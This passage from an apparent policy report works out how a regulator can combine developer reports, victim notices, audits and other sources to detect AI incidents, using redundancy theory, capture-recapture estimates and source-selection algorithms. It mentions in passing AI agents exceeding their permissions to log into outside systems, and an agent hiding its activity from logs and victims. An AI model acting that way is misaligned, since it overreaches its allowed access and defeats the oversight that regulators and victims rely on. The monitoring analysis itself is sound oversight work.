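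In the earlier example, the developer's classifier missed 10 of 100 incidents. An auditor with an equally good but fully independent model would find nine of those ten, but one whose model made the same mistakes would find none, and its clean result would make the regulator more confident in the developer's result. Buying the model from a different company may help, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this will not guarantee independence. The auditor could also give its model different information, such as a list of who owns which storage accounts. With that list, even a copy of the developer's model might flag the backup agent's login as an intrusion.

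### Landau's case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) argues against the instinct to cut duplication, which might lead a government facing these problems to pay for only one good source. It opens with an aircraft that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot could compensate with the plane's other features. Public administrators, by contrast, often treated any overlap between agencies as waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) gives the US defence department's planning system under Robert McNamara as an example of the ideal Landau opposed, an organisation with no duplication.

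Landau objected that in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). If one agency produces the only account of an event, nobody has anything to compare it with. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, Indian governments of the Mogul period used at least three parallel channels to survey their provinces, despite the extra effort.

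A regulator can use two sources to find an error even when neither is fully reliable. For example, a victim's log may contradict the developer's count of the machines its agent reached. But this works only if the two accounts could have differed. If an auditor copies the count from the developer's report, the two will always match, even when the count is wrong.

### Sagan's objections

Sometimes an added safeguard makes a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could backfire. He described three mechanisms: a new component can cause a failure that disables all the others, people can put in less effort because they expect others to do the work, and organisations can take greater risks because they feel protected (quoted at length in Farnam Street's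 *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*).

Sagan illustrates the first mechanism with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if another fails, but it can also explode and destroy the rest. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are such explosions. Suppose also that each engine has a 1% chance of failing during a flight, and that the plane can fly on any one engine. With one engine, the chance of losing all power is 1%. With two it falls to about 0.8%, but with three it rises to 1.2%, higher than with a single engine, because any of the three could explode.

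This mechanism applies much less to watching a system than to operating one. An auditor who overlooks an intrusion has not caused it, and the victim can still report it. The main exceptions are watchers who can affect the system or the other watchers. An auditor who can edit a log could damage the record that everybody uses, and an official with access to a model's weights could steal them. Read-only access removes most of the first danger, and inspecting weights only on the developer's premises reduces the second. A source can also obstruct the others by sending so many false alarms that officials have no time for anything else.

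Slackening, which Sagan calls social shirking, is a more serious problem for watchers than for operators. An operator who stops working usually causes a visible failure, but when a watcher stops paying attention, everything looks normal until somebody else discovers an incident. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) connects shirking to research on bystanders, who are less likely to act when others are present. When a situation is ambiguous, people also look at how others react, and if nobody seems worried, everyone may conclude that nothing is wrong. An auditor who sees that the developer has dismissed an alert may treat the dismissal as evidence that there is no problem. Auditors can guard against this by judging a sample of alerts before they learn what the developer decided.

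Adding a second source would do harm only if it made the people running both sources much less careful. One source that misses 20% of incidents is better than two independent sources only if each of the two misses more than about 45%, since 45% of 45% is about 20%. If a quarter of their misses have a shared cause, the threshold falls to about 41%. It is more likely that the regulator pays for two sources and gets less protection than it expected. If each source's miss rate rose from 20% to 30%, two independent sources would together miss 9% of incidents instead of 4%.

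Sagan assumed how much guards slacken rather than measuring it, and Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the result depends heavily on that assumption. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness, so a force of six is useless. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force becomes considerably more effective as it grows, then slowly declines. With a 5% reduction, it quickly approaches full effectiveness. Bunn found no public data that could show which version was right. He also pointed out that adding people can make each one more reliable, for example by allowing a rule that nobody performs a critical task alone.

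Bunn recommended measuring performance in mock attacks, and regulators could test AI monitoring in a similar way by staging incidents. To detect slackening, a regulator would have to compare how well reviewers perform when they believe they are the only check and when they know others will check after them. The reviewers must not know which sessions are staged, because people are unlikely to slacken when they know they are being tested.

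Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a guard force supported two of Sagan's mechanisms. Failures that disable the whole system made extra guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted resources and made those failures worse. Feeling too safe did not make extra guards counterproductive by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common failure. The simulation shows that the mechanisms can work as Sagan described, but because it assumes his hypotheses, it cannot show how strong they are in real organisations.

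Overconfidence matters for AI monitoring mainly because it affects the people being watched and those who authorise their work. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, so the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the cold might affect the first seal. Four senior managers at the company that made the boosters had supported a delay, but changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals. A developer could make the same mistake by giving an agent wider permissions because two monitors were watching it, even though both read the same log.

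## Measuring overlap and estimating what every source missed

A regulator can count how often its sources report the same incident. It can use that overlap to work out what it would lose without a given source. Under strong assumptions, it can also estimate how many incidents no source reported, which it can't observe directly.

### Matching the reports

Before counting overlap, officials must decide which reports concern the same incident, a task statisticians call record linkage. In the backup case, the storage company might report that an unknown person logged in at 2:14 a.m. with a valid password, while the developer reports that a coding agent exceeded its permissions during a repair. The two reports share almost no wording, and neither names the other company. But if both include the time and network address of the login, officials can match them in minutes.

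If officials fail to match two reports of the same incident, they count it twice, which exaggerates the number of known incidents and understates the overlap between sources. If they mistakenly match reports of two different incidents, they count only one, and the other may never be investigated.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had to identify duplicate records when they combined the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC, a third public collection of AI incidents and controversies. They first joined records that shared a database number or a news article's web address. They then grouped records that were dated within 45 days of each other and used similar words, and a language model divided each group into separate incidents. When the model judged that two entries by human editors described the same incident, two further runs judged the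 pair without seeing the first answer, and the majority decided. The researchers told the model to keep records apart when unsure because they considered a duplicate less harmful than a lost incident.

A regulator could use a similar procedure for confidential reports, but comparing wording would not have linked the two reports in the backup case. A time window can also separate reports of the same event. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the date in the database was typically 117 days after the harm began. Officials should therefore compare the dates of events, not the dates reports arrived. Unlike researchers, they can also telephone both reporters and ask whether they are describing the same event.

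Editors of the AI Incident Database link new reports to existing incidents by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a tool that would reduce this work by searching the database for related incidents, leaving the final decision to the editors.

Shared identifiers would make much of this searching unnecessary. In computer security, the CVE system gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a shared number. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) counted 141,076 entries in that system and used it as one of two models for the AI Incident Database. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) later proposed an identifier made up of the issuing organisation, an incident number and a variant number. A variant is a further event involving the same system, causes and kind of harm, so the scheme would also help sources count recurring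 failures consistently.

When a developer warns an affected company, it could include a case number for both to quote in their reports. If neither yet knows about the other, officials need to match the reports using technical details that both might hold, such as the stolen credentials and the server name that linked OpenAI's records to Hugging Face's.

### Overlap in incidents, facts and speed

Suppose a regulator has matched a year's reports. Source 1, developers' incident reports, lists 60 incidents. Source 2, notices from victims, lists 40. The two lists have 24 incidents in common.

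| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Union: incidents on at least one list | 60 + 40 − 24 | 76 |
| Jaccard index: share of the union that is on both lists | 24 / 76 | 0.32 |
| Overlap coefficient: share of the shorter list that is also on the longer one | 24 / 40 | 0.60 |
| Unique contribution of developers' reports | 60 − 24 | 36 |
| Unique contribution of victims' notices | 40 − 24 | 16 |

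The sources look fairly different by the Jaccard index (0.32) but fairly similar by the overlap coefficient (0.60). Much of this gap comes from the lists' different lengths. Even if all 40 of the victims' incidents were also on the developers' list, the Jaccard index would be only 40/60, or 0.67, while the overlap coefficient would be 1. The overlap coefficient is therefore better for showing when one source adds no incidents to another. Unique contributions are more useful than either ratio to a regulator thinking of dropping a source, because they count the incidents the regulator would no longer hear about.

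These figures don't measure what the reports contain. Suppose the regulator wants five facts about each of the 24 shared incidents: when it happened, who suffered, how badly, which model was involved and which safeguard failed. Of these 120 facts, developers supply 72 and victims supply 60, including 30 that both supply, so together they supply 102. Without the victims' notices, the regulator would lose 16 incidents and 30 facts about incidents it still knew of. It also couldn't cross-check the 30 facts that both sources now supply.

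Reporting delays can make overlap look lower than it is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that databases typically record AI incidents by the date of the report, which can be days to months after the event. Suppose all the victims' notices arrive within a month, but 15 developer reports take longer, and all 15 concern incidents that victims have already reported. After a month the regulator has 45 reports from developers and 40 from victims, with nine incidents in common. The union is already at its final size of 76 incidents, but the overlap coefficient is 0.23 and will rise to 0.60 when the late reports arrive.

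A regulator should therefore wait for late reports before measuring overlap, or use past delays to estimate how many are still to come. It should measure speed separately, for example by recording how many days earlier the faster source reported each shared incident. In this example, the victims' notices would tell officials sooner about 15 incidents they would have heard about anyway.

### How much a second source adds

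Conditional mutual information measures how much a second source reduces the regulator's uncertainty once it has seen the first. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether a session was an incident, and let S1 and S2 be what the two sources report about it. The formula is

I(Y; S2 | S1) = H(Y | S1) − H(Y | S1, S2)

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" has probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a question whose answer is already known has none.

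Suppose the 76 known incidents come from 1,000 suspicious sessions, of which 100 were incidents, and neither source reports a false one. Before any reports arrive, the uncertainty about each session averages 0.469 bits. The developers' reports reduce it to 0.239 by identifying 60 incidents, which leaves 40 among the other 940 sessions. The victims' notices then identify 16 more and reduce it to 0.161. The conditional mutual information between the notices and whether a session was an incident, given the developers' reports, is therefore 0.078 bits per session. Without the developers' reports, the same notices would have removed 0.145 bits, so the developers' reports had already provided nearly half of the information in the notices.

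If victims had reported only incidents also on the developers' list, the result would be zero for the question of whether an incident happened, but their notices could still remove a good deal of uncertainty about who suffered.

The calculation requires the true answer for every session, including those neither source reported, and the regulator usually doesn't have these answers. It could get some from staged incidents or from a fully investigated sample. The measure also gives a trivial incident the same weight as a disastrous one, so a source that reports only a few severe cases will get a low score.

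### Matching 1,901 incidents to company filings

Allmendinger and colleagues measured the overlap between AI incidents in public databases and the risks companies describe to investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the three databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had a company's filings from both before and after the event.

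The study matched incidents to filings by type of risk, using 24 categories such as privacy violations and attacks on AI systems. This was sensible for its question, since a filing written before an incident can warn of that type of harm but cannot describe the event. Language models did most of the classification, and people checked samples. For half of the incidents (950), the company's filings did not mention the type of risk before or after the event. They mentioned it both before and after in 845 incidents, only after in 99, and only before in seven.

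The result depends heavily on what counts as a match.

| What the filings must contain to count as a match | Incidents without a match |
|---|---|
| Any harm from AI | 26% |
| A harm in the same one of 7 broad groups | 42% |
| A harm in the same one of 24 risk types | 50% |
| The incident itself, reported by the company | 98% |

Only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) fall outside the last row. An AI regulator that relied on these filings to detect incidents would miss nearly all of them, even though half of the incidents "match" by risk type.

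Some matches would also occur by chance, because a company that lists many risks will match many incidents. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, companies still appeared to have disclosed 45% of the risks beforehand, the same as in the real data. But the real and shuffled data differed by type of harm. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand for 62% of system failures, compared with 54% in the shuffled data, and for only 1% of harms to society such as disinformation, compared with 29%. Companies disclose risks that could cost them money, so they tend to omit harms for which nobody can easily sue.

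The study covers few frontier developers because it excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. It also shares the databases' bias towards events that attract press coverage. A match is a poor measure of the disclosure's quality. In a sample of 94 incidents whose risk type appeared in the filings both before and after the incident, almost half of the matching passages were general warnings about the company's AI.

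### Estimating incidents on neither list

The developers and victims in the invented example reported 76 incidents between them. The regulator can estimate how many incidents both groups missed by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then later catch a second group and count how many have marks.

The 40 incidents on the victims' list serve as the second catch. Developers had reported 24 of them, or 60%. If developers also report 60% of all other incidents, the 60 incidents on their list are 60% of the total, so the total is 100. In general, if the lists contain n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is

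N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

With 76 incidents known, about 24 are on neither list. The formula tends to overestimate in small samples and fails completely if the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's correction reduces both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 61 × 41 / 25 − 1 ≈ 99

The usual 95% interval around Chapman's estimate runs from about 81 to 118. It covers only the play of chance and takes the following assumptions for granted:

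- Both sources cover the same period, the same companies and the same definition of an incident.
- Every report describes a real incident.
- Officials have matched the reports correctly.
- Being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other.
- At least one of the sources is equally likely to catch every incident.

Matching errors can change the result as much as chance does. If officials missed six of the 24 matches, the estimate would rise to 60 × 40 / 18, or 133. If they added six false matches, it would fall to 80. Counting too early has a similar effect. In the example of late reports, the regulator had 45 and 40 reports after a month, with nine incidents in common. The estimate would then be 200.

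### When the sources are not independent

The hardest assumption to defend is that the sources are independent. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that this assumption is often questionable in disease monitoring and that researchers generally cannot verify it from the data. AI monitoring has the same difficulty. Lists can overlap more if a developer files its own report after reading a victim's complaint, or less if a victim stays silent because the developer has promised to tell the authorities.

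The odds ratio measures the strength of such a link. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a developer reporting an incident are twice as high when the victim has reported it as when the victim hasn't. If U is the number of incidents on neither list, the odds ratio is (24 × U) / (36 × 16), so U is 24 times the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | On neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 88 |
| 1 (independent) | 24 | 100 |
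| 2 | 48 | 124 |
| 4 | 96 | 172 |

All four rows fit the regulator's data equally well, because they differ only in the number of incidents that nobody reported. Without other evidence, the regulator should give the whole range instead of a single estimate. If it is confident that an incident on one list is more likely to be on another, it can treat 100 as a rough minimum.

An incident on one list can be more likely to appear on the other even if developers and victims never communicate. Suppose there were 125 incidents, 25 conspicuous and 100 obscure. Developers and victims each report 80% of the conspicuous ones, so each lists 20 and they share 16. Developers report 40 of the obscure ones and victims report 20, with 8 in common. The totals are again 60, 40 and 24, and the formula again gives 100, which is 25 too few. The regulator can correct this error if it knows which incidents were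 conspicuous. Applying the formula to each group separately gives 25 conspicuous incidents and 100 obscure ones, which is correct.

A third source provides some evidence about dependence. Suppose journalists report 36 incidents, eight of which were on neither of the other lists.

| Who else reported the incident | Journalists reported it | Journalists did not |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and victims | 12 | 12 |
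| Developers only | 12 | 24 |
| Victims only | 4 | 12 |
| Neither | 8 | Unknown |

The regulator knows all four counts for the incidents that journalists reported, so it can calculate the odds ratio between developer and victim reports: (12 × 8) / (12 × 4) = 2. If the same ratio holds among incidents that journalists missed, the number that all three sources missed is 2 × 24 × 12 / 12, or 48, and the total is 132.

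Log-linear models apply this idea to any number of lists. For three lists, let a, b and c equal 1 if developers, victims and journalists respectively reported an incident, and 0 if they did not. The model describes the expected number of incidents with each pattern as

log(expected number) = u + u₁a + u₂b + u₃c + u₁₂ab + u₁₃ac + u₂₃bc

The terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ reflect how readily each source catches incidents, and the terms with two-digit subscripts describe the link between each pair of sources. A full model would also let the link between two sources depend on the third, but the seven known counts are too few to estimate that eighth term, so the regulator has to assume it is zero. Adding a third source therefore lets the regulator replace the assumption of independence with a weaker one, but the regulator still can't test it.

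The regulator must also decide which links between sources to include. A model that treats all three sources as independent fits the table's seven counts well enough that a standard test would not reject it, but it gives a total of about 99 instead of 132. Adding more lists doesn't remove this problem, and it makes each count smaller and less reliable.

### Deadly incidents in the Central Mediterranean

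*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applied these ideas to migrant deaths at sea. It used 1,562 incidents from 2014 to 2025 in a database run by the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency. In those incidents, 25,712 people died or went missing.

The database names the sources for each incident. Zens and Sigman sorted these sources into four lists: international organisations, governments, non-governmental organisations and the media. International organisations reported 72% of the known incidents, the media 30%, non-governmental organisations 17% and governments 11%. The researchers expected the lists to depend on each other, for instance because journalists use government press releases.

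The model assumes that incidents belong to several hidden groups, each with its own chance of appearing on each list. These groups resemble the split between conspicuous and obscure incidents, but the model infers them from the data. It also allows reporting to change over time and to depend on the number of deaths.

Under the model, there was a 95% probability that between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents had occurred, which would mean the database was missing between 608 and 1,390 of them. It contained 53 to 72% of all incidents but 62 to 81% of all deaths, because incidents with more deaths were more likely to be reported. An AI regulator should likewise expect its sources to cover a larger share of the harm than of the incidents, at least where severe harm is easier to notice.

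Even with more than 1,500 incidents and four lists, the highest estimate of the number of missing incidents is more than twice the lowest. The range also depends on how one team recorded its sources. If staff learned of a shipwreck from a UN agency and did not look for newspaper articles, the data would wrongly show that the media had missed it. Zens and Sigman therefore describe their result as an estimate of what this database missed. They checked it by also grouping the sources into three and five lists.

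### AI incident databases and nested lists

The public AI incident databases seem an obvious place to try capture-recapture, but no published study appears to have matched their entries to count the incidents they share. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, but they did not measure the overlap. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the structure of the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and found only six compatible data fields, including the title, date, developer and deployer, which makes linking the records harder.

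Allmendinger and colleagues came closest, since they merged all three databases. Of their 9,001 incidents, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined. The other 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor and matched no entry in the other two. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate also depends on how many of the 2,872 the monitor contained, which these figures don't show. The estimate would be about 38,000 incidents if the monitor contained 500 of them, and about 14,600 if it contained 1,500. The researchers have released their data, so someone may be able to count the overlap.

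Even with that count, the estimate would be hard to defend. All three databases rely heavily on the press, so they tend to miss incidents it doesn't report. They also exchange material directly. By May 2024, AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts reflect who publishes and cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen. It counts a malware campaign as one record, however many victims it had. The OECD says its entries are probably only a subset of AI incidents worldwide.

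The formula can't estimate how many incidents were missed when one list contains the whole of another. Suppose all 27 loss-of-control incidents that OpenAI had allegedly published are among 80 that it disclosed to California's investigators. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is then 80 × 27 / 27, or 80, which implies that nobody missed anything. But the company chose the 27 from incidents it already knew about, so they couldn't include one that it had missed. The formula would return 80 whether the true total was 80 or 800. Trying different odds ratios doesn't help, because every finite ratio gives the same answer when no incident appears only on the shorter list.

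The same thing happens when a regulator compares a developer's mandated reports with the log the developer compiled them from. The two match perfectly, so the calculation suggests that the log is complete.

### A random sample as the second list

A regulator can avoid guessing about dependence by creating a second list through random sampling. If it draws the sample without regard to which incidents anyone has reported, the sample is independent of the other sources by design.

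Suppose a developer's log contains 5,000 sessions in which agents connected to outside networks. An auditor picks 500 at random, a 10% sample, and investigates each one thoroughly. Twelve turn out to be incidents, and the developer had reported three of them. The regulator can estimate that about 120 incidents occurred (12 / 0.10) and that the developer reported a quarter of them.

Both estimates are imprecise because the sample contains so few incidents. The 95% interval is about 60 to 200 for the total and about 5% to 57% for the share reported. The regulator could reasonably conclude that many incidents had gone unreported, but not that the developer was doing worse than a competitor that had reported 40%. If the sample had contained no incidents, the log could still have contained up to about 28.

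Ge and colleagues describe a way to get more from the same sample, which they call an anchor stream. The regulator already has every reported incident on file, so it only needs the sample to estimate the unreported ones:

N = reported incidents + (unreported incidents in the sample / share sampled)

If the developer reported 30 incidents in total, the estimate is 30 + 9 / 0.10, or 120 again. But the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, falls from about 33 to 28. The method can also correct for false reports. Suppose the regulator has 40 reports, and the sample includes four of the reported sessions, three of which were real incidents. The regulator would then count three-quarters of the 40 reports, or 30 again.

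Ge and colleagues developed this correction to count breast cancer recurrences in the Atlanta area. An existing system had been signalling possible recurrences since 2013, but some signals could be wrong. In May 2022 the researchers drew a random sample of 200 patients from a cancer registry, and trained staff reviewed their medical records to find out whose cancer had returned.

A regulator can merge developers' reports, victims' notices, whistleblowers' disclosures and press articles into one list and compare that list with a random sample. This method works however much the sources depend on each other, so the regulator doesn't need to know whether journalists copied from developers or victims stayed silent. For AI monitoring, it provides a much firmer basis for an estimate than the overlap between existing sources.

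The method assumes that auditors correctly classify every session in the sample. If they overlook a third of the incidents they examine, the estimate will be about a third too low. A smaller sample that auditors have time to investigate, by calling customers and tracing addresses, may therefore be better than a larger one read only by software.

Like any audit sample, this one can't include incidents missing from the log, but outside reports can help the regulator estimate how many are missing. Suppose officials trace 20 victims' reports to the developer's agents without using the log, for example through the customers' own server records, and then find 16 of the sessions in the log. If other incidents are equally likely to be logged, the log contains about 80% of them, and the estimate rises from 120 to 150. But this adjustment is another capture-recapture calculation, so it again assumes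 independence. An agent that hides its activity from the log may also hide it from the victim, and neither the sample nor the victims' reports would reveal such a case.

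## Choosing which sources to keep

A regulator that measures the overlap between its sources may find that some add few incidents to those found through the others. Dropping one of these sources would save money and spare companies some paperwork, but it would remove a backup. The value of each source depends on which others the regulator keeps, so the regulator has to compare sets of sources instead of ranking them one by one.

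### Coverage within a budget

Let S be the set of sources the regulator keeps, c_j the yearly cost of source j, and B the budget. Each incident i has a weight w_i for its severity. The regulator is looking for the set S that maximises

F(S) = the sum of w_i over all incidents that at least one source in S reports

while the costs c_j of the sources in S add up to no more than B.

An incident counts once in F however many sources report it, so a source adds less when the regulator already has others. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. If the set T contains everything in S and perhaps more, and x is a source in neither, then

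F(S with x) − F(S) ≥ F(T with x) − F(T)

The invented example below has 100 incidents and six possible sources. Telemetry costs 4 units a year, external audits and the government's own tests cost 3 each, and mandated reports, victims' notices and whistleblowers cost 1 each. For simplicity, every incident counts equally, and each source reports every incident of the kinds it can detect.

| Kind of incident | Number | Sources that report it |
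|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | 30 | Telemetry, mandated reports |
| Agents reaching outside systems | 20 | Telemetry, mandated reports, victims |
| Harm visible to users | 20 | Telemetry, victims |
| Safeguard failures that nobody has exploited | 15 | Audit, government tests |
| Incidents the developer conceals | 10 | Audit, whistleblowers |
| Incidents involving open-weight copies | 5 | Victims, government tests |

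Telemetry covers 70 incidents, more than any other source. If the regulator already has mandated reports, telemetry adds only 20, and if it has victims' notices as well, telemetry adds none.

The cheapest way to cover all 100 incidents is to keep mandated reports, victims' notices and audits, at a total cost of 5. With six sources there are only 64 possible sets, so an official could check them all in a spreadsheet. With thirty there would be more than a billion, and the regulator would need a method that doesn't check every set.

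### The greedy algorithm

The usual shortcut is the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds whichever source covers the most new incidents per unit of cost. In the example it makes these choices:

| Step | Source added | New incidents | Cost | New incidents per unit of cost | Total covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mandated reports | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | Victims' notices | 25 | 1 | 25 | 75 |
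| 3 | Whistleblowers | 10 | 1 | 10 | 85 |
| 4 | Audit or government tests | 15 | 3 | 5 | 100 |

The algorithm spends 6, one more than necessary. At the third step, it picks whistleblowers because they add 10 incidents per unit and audits add only 8.3, although an audit would have covered the same concealed incidents. With a budget of 5, the algorithm would do worse, stopping at 85 incidents with 2 units unspent because every remaining source costs at least 3.

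When all sources cost the same and the regulator can keep k of them, the greedy algorithm covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the number of incidents that the best set of k sources covers. Suppose the best set covers 100 incidents and the algorithm has covered 40 so far. Adding the whole best set would bring in at least the missing 60, so at least one source in it must add 60/k or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best total. That fraction is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

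For problems like this one, *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) notes that no efficient method can guarantee a better fraction, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. Actual results are often much better than the guarantee. If the regulator could keep any three of the six sources regardless of cost, the algorithm would pick telemetry, then audits, then either victims' notices or government tests, and cover all 100 incidents.

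The guarantee no longer holds when sources differ in cost. Suppose one source costs 1 and reports two incidents, while another costs 100 and reports 100 different ones. With a budget of 100, the algorithm picks the first source because it reports more incidents per unit of cost. The remaining 99 is too little for the second source, so the regulator learns of two incidents instead of 100.

A modified version also considers the best single source the regulator can afford and keeps whichever result is better. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) proved that this version achieves at least 40.5% of the best possible coverage. The original proof of the long-cited earlier figure, 39.3%, had a gap. The paper also shows how to calculate an upper limit on the best possible coverage for the regulator's own data, which the regulator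 could use to see how much a longer search could gain at most.

Weighting incidents by severity can change which sources a regulator should keep. With a budget of 2 and equal weights, the regulator should keep mandated reports and victims' notices, which cover 75 incidents. If each concealed incident counts five times as much as any other, mandated reports and whistleblowers score 100, while mandated reports and victims' notices still score 75. No algorithm can set these weights, but if officials disagree about them, they can run the calculation with each set and see whether the choice changes.

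### Why telemetry only looks dispensable

The cheapest set leaves out telemetry, but mandated reports and audits depend on the developer's logs. Without logs, the reports would omit the 30 cases of customer misuse and auditors would miss the 10 concealed incidents, so coverage would fall from 100 incidents to 60.

Even if the regulator doesn't receive telemetry, the developer still has to keep it and somebody has to check it. Requiring developers to retain logs, and testing those logs with random samples and staged incidents, may cost much less than a continuous feed. But the calculation would give this rule no value by itself, because it reports no incidents. It adds value only alongside mandated reports and audits, where it restores 40 incidents. Returns then increase instead of diminishing, so F is no longer submodular, the guarantees above don't apply, and a greedy algorithm might never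 select the rule. The regulator should therefore include log retention in every set it considers.

The example also assumes that no source misses anything within its range. Suppose instead that each source misses 20% of the incidents it could report, independently of the others. Mandated reports, victims' notices and audits would then cover about 83 incidents, and telemetry would add almost nine more. If the developer compiled the mandated reports from the same telemetry and both missed the same incidents, telemetry would add only about three. The beta-factor calculation gives results between these extremes, so the regulator needs to know roughly how often telemetry and mandated reports fail together before it can estimate how many incidents telemetry would add.

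### Two source holders for every kind of incident

A regulator that wants protection as well as coverage can require at least two separate source holders for each kind of incident, where possible. In the example, this more than doubles the cost.

Only audits and government tests reveal safeguard failures that nobody has exploited, so the regulator needs both, at a total cost of 6. Concealed incidents require whistleblowers as well as audits, which raises the total to 7. Victims' notices provide the second source for open-weight copies and raise the total to 8. Harm visible to users requires telemetry as well as victims' notices, which raises the total to 12.

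Monitoring customer misuse still depends on the developer alone. Telemetry and mandated reports both cover it, but the developer holds them, so paying for both would not satisfy the requirement. Under this rule, the regulator would drop mandated reports, the source that offered the most per unit of cost at the start. In practice, it should probably spend the extra unit to keep them, because a developer can face a penalty for a false report and a report can explain an event that telemetry only records.

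To detect misuse without relying on the developer, the regulator would need an outside source, such as cloud providers' records or fraud complaints to the police. Spending more on the same six sources would not solve this problem. If a new source revealed half of the misuse, the regulator would still learn of 15 of the 30 misuse incidents when the developer withheld everything.

### Testing a removal before making it

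A regulator can start by removing one source on paper and counting the incidents it would no longer learn about. In the example, removing any one of the six sources loses no incidents, because at least two sources cover each kind of incident. Each source looks dispensable, but the regulator can't drop all six. If it drops telemetry and then mandated reports, it loses 30 incidents.

Officials therefore have to repeat the calculation each time they remove a source, and also test removing sources in pairs. In the example, they would miss 20 incidents if they lost both telemetry and victims' notices, and 15 if they lost both audits and government tests. They should count the facts they would lose as well as the incidents.

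The next step is to check whether real incidents would still have been discovered without the source. The best-documented cases from 2026 arose in training or evaluation, not in public use. For example, the Hugging Face intrusion happened during an evaluation. By OpenAI's account, the company would have discovered the attack through its own alert even without the victim's notice. If California's conflicting account is right, the whole incident might have stayed hidden without that notice, along with the Medicare intrusion that OpenAI found when it later searched old runs.

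A replay can understate how useful a source could be. Removing mandated reports would have changed nothing in the four cases from 2026 where their role is known, mainly because no law covered those events. The regulator should replay those cases again under the definition of a reportable incident it is considering, such as one that includes any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems. Replays also use only incidents that somebody noticed, so they miss the value of a source that could have caught the others. The regulator should also test sources on staged incidents and random samples.

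Officials could also test whether they need a source by having the staff who handle cases work without it for three months. A separate official would collect the source's reports and pass on only those about immediate danger. After the three months, the staff would read the rest and see which cases they had missed or misjudged.

After testing the sources, the regulator should test each source holder, because one decision by a developer can remove several sources at once. The table compares three sets from the example, each of which covers 100 incidents when everyone cooperates. It assumes that complete logs exist and that the developer can also block audits.

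| Source holder lost | Reports, victims, audit (cost 5) | Reports, victims, whistleblowers, government tests (cost 6) | Everything except reports (cost 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 45 | 70 | 70 |
| Victims | 75 | 80 | 100 |
| Auditor | 75 | Not used | 100 |
| Employees | Not used | 90 | 100 |
| Government testers | Not used | 85 | 100 |

If the regulator breaks the tie in the greedy algorithm's last step by choosing government tests, the resulting set costs 6 units instead of 5 but covers 70 incidents instead of 45 when the developer stops cooperating. No combination of the six sources covers more in that case. Spending another 6 units on the most expensive set protects only against losing a party other than the developer. A regulator that worries mainly about an uncooperative developer could reasonably choose the 6-unit set and spend the savings on an outside source of information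 about misuse.

If a source still looks unnecessary after these tests, the regulator should first try to reduce the burden it creates, and close it only as a last resort. Much of that burden often comes from separate forms, deadlines and portals, which officials can merge without interrupting reporting.

### Information that changes no decision

Coverage counts every reported incident as useful, but a regulator may already know enough to act or have no power to act. The value of information is how much better a regulator can expect the results of its decisions to be with a source than without it.

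Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a filter on a popular coding agent has stopped working. Suspending the agent would cost customers $2 million. Leaving it running would cause $30 million of harm if the filter is broken, so the expected cost is $3 million. Without more information, the regulator should suspend the agent.

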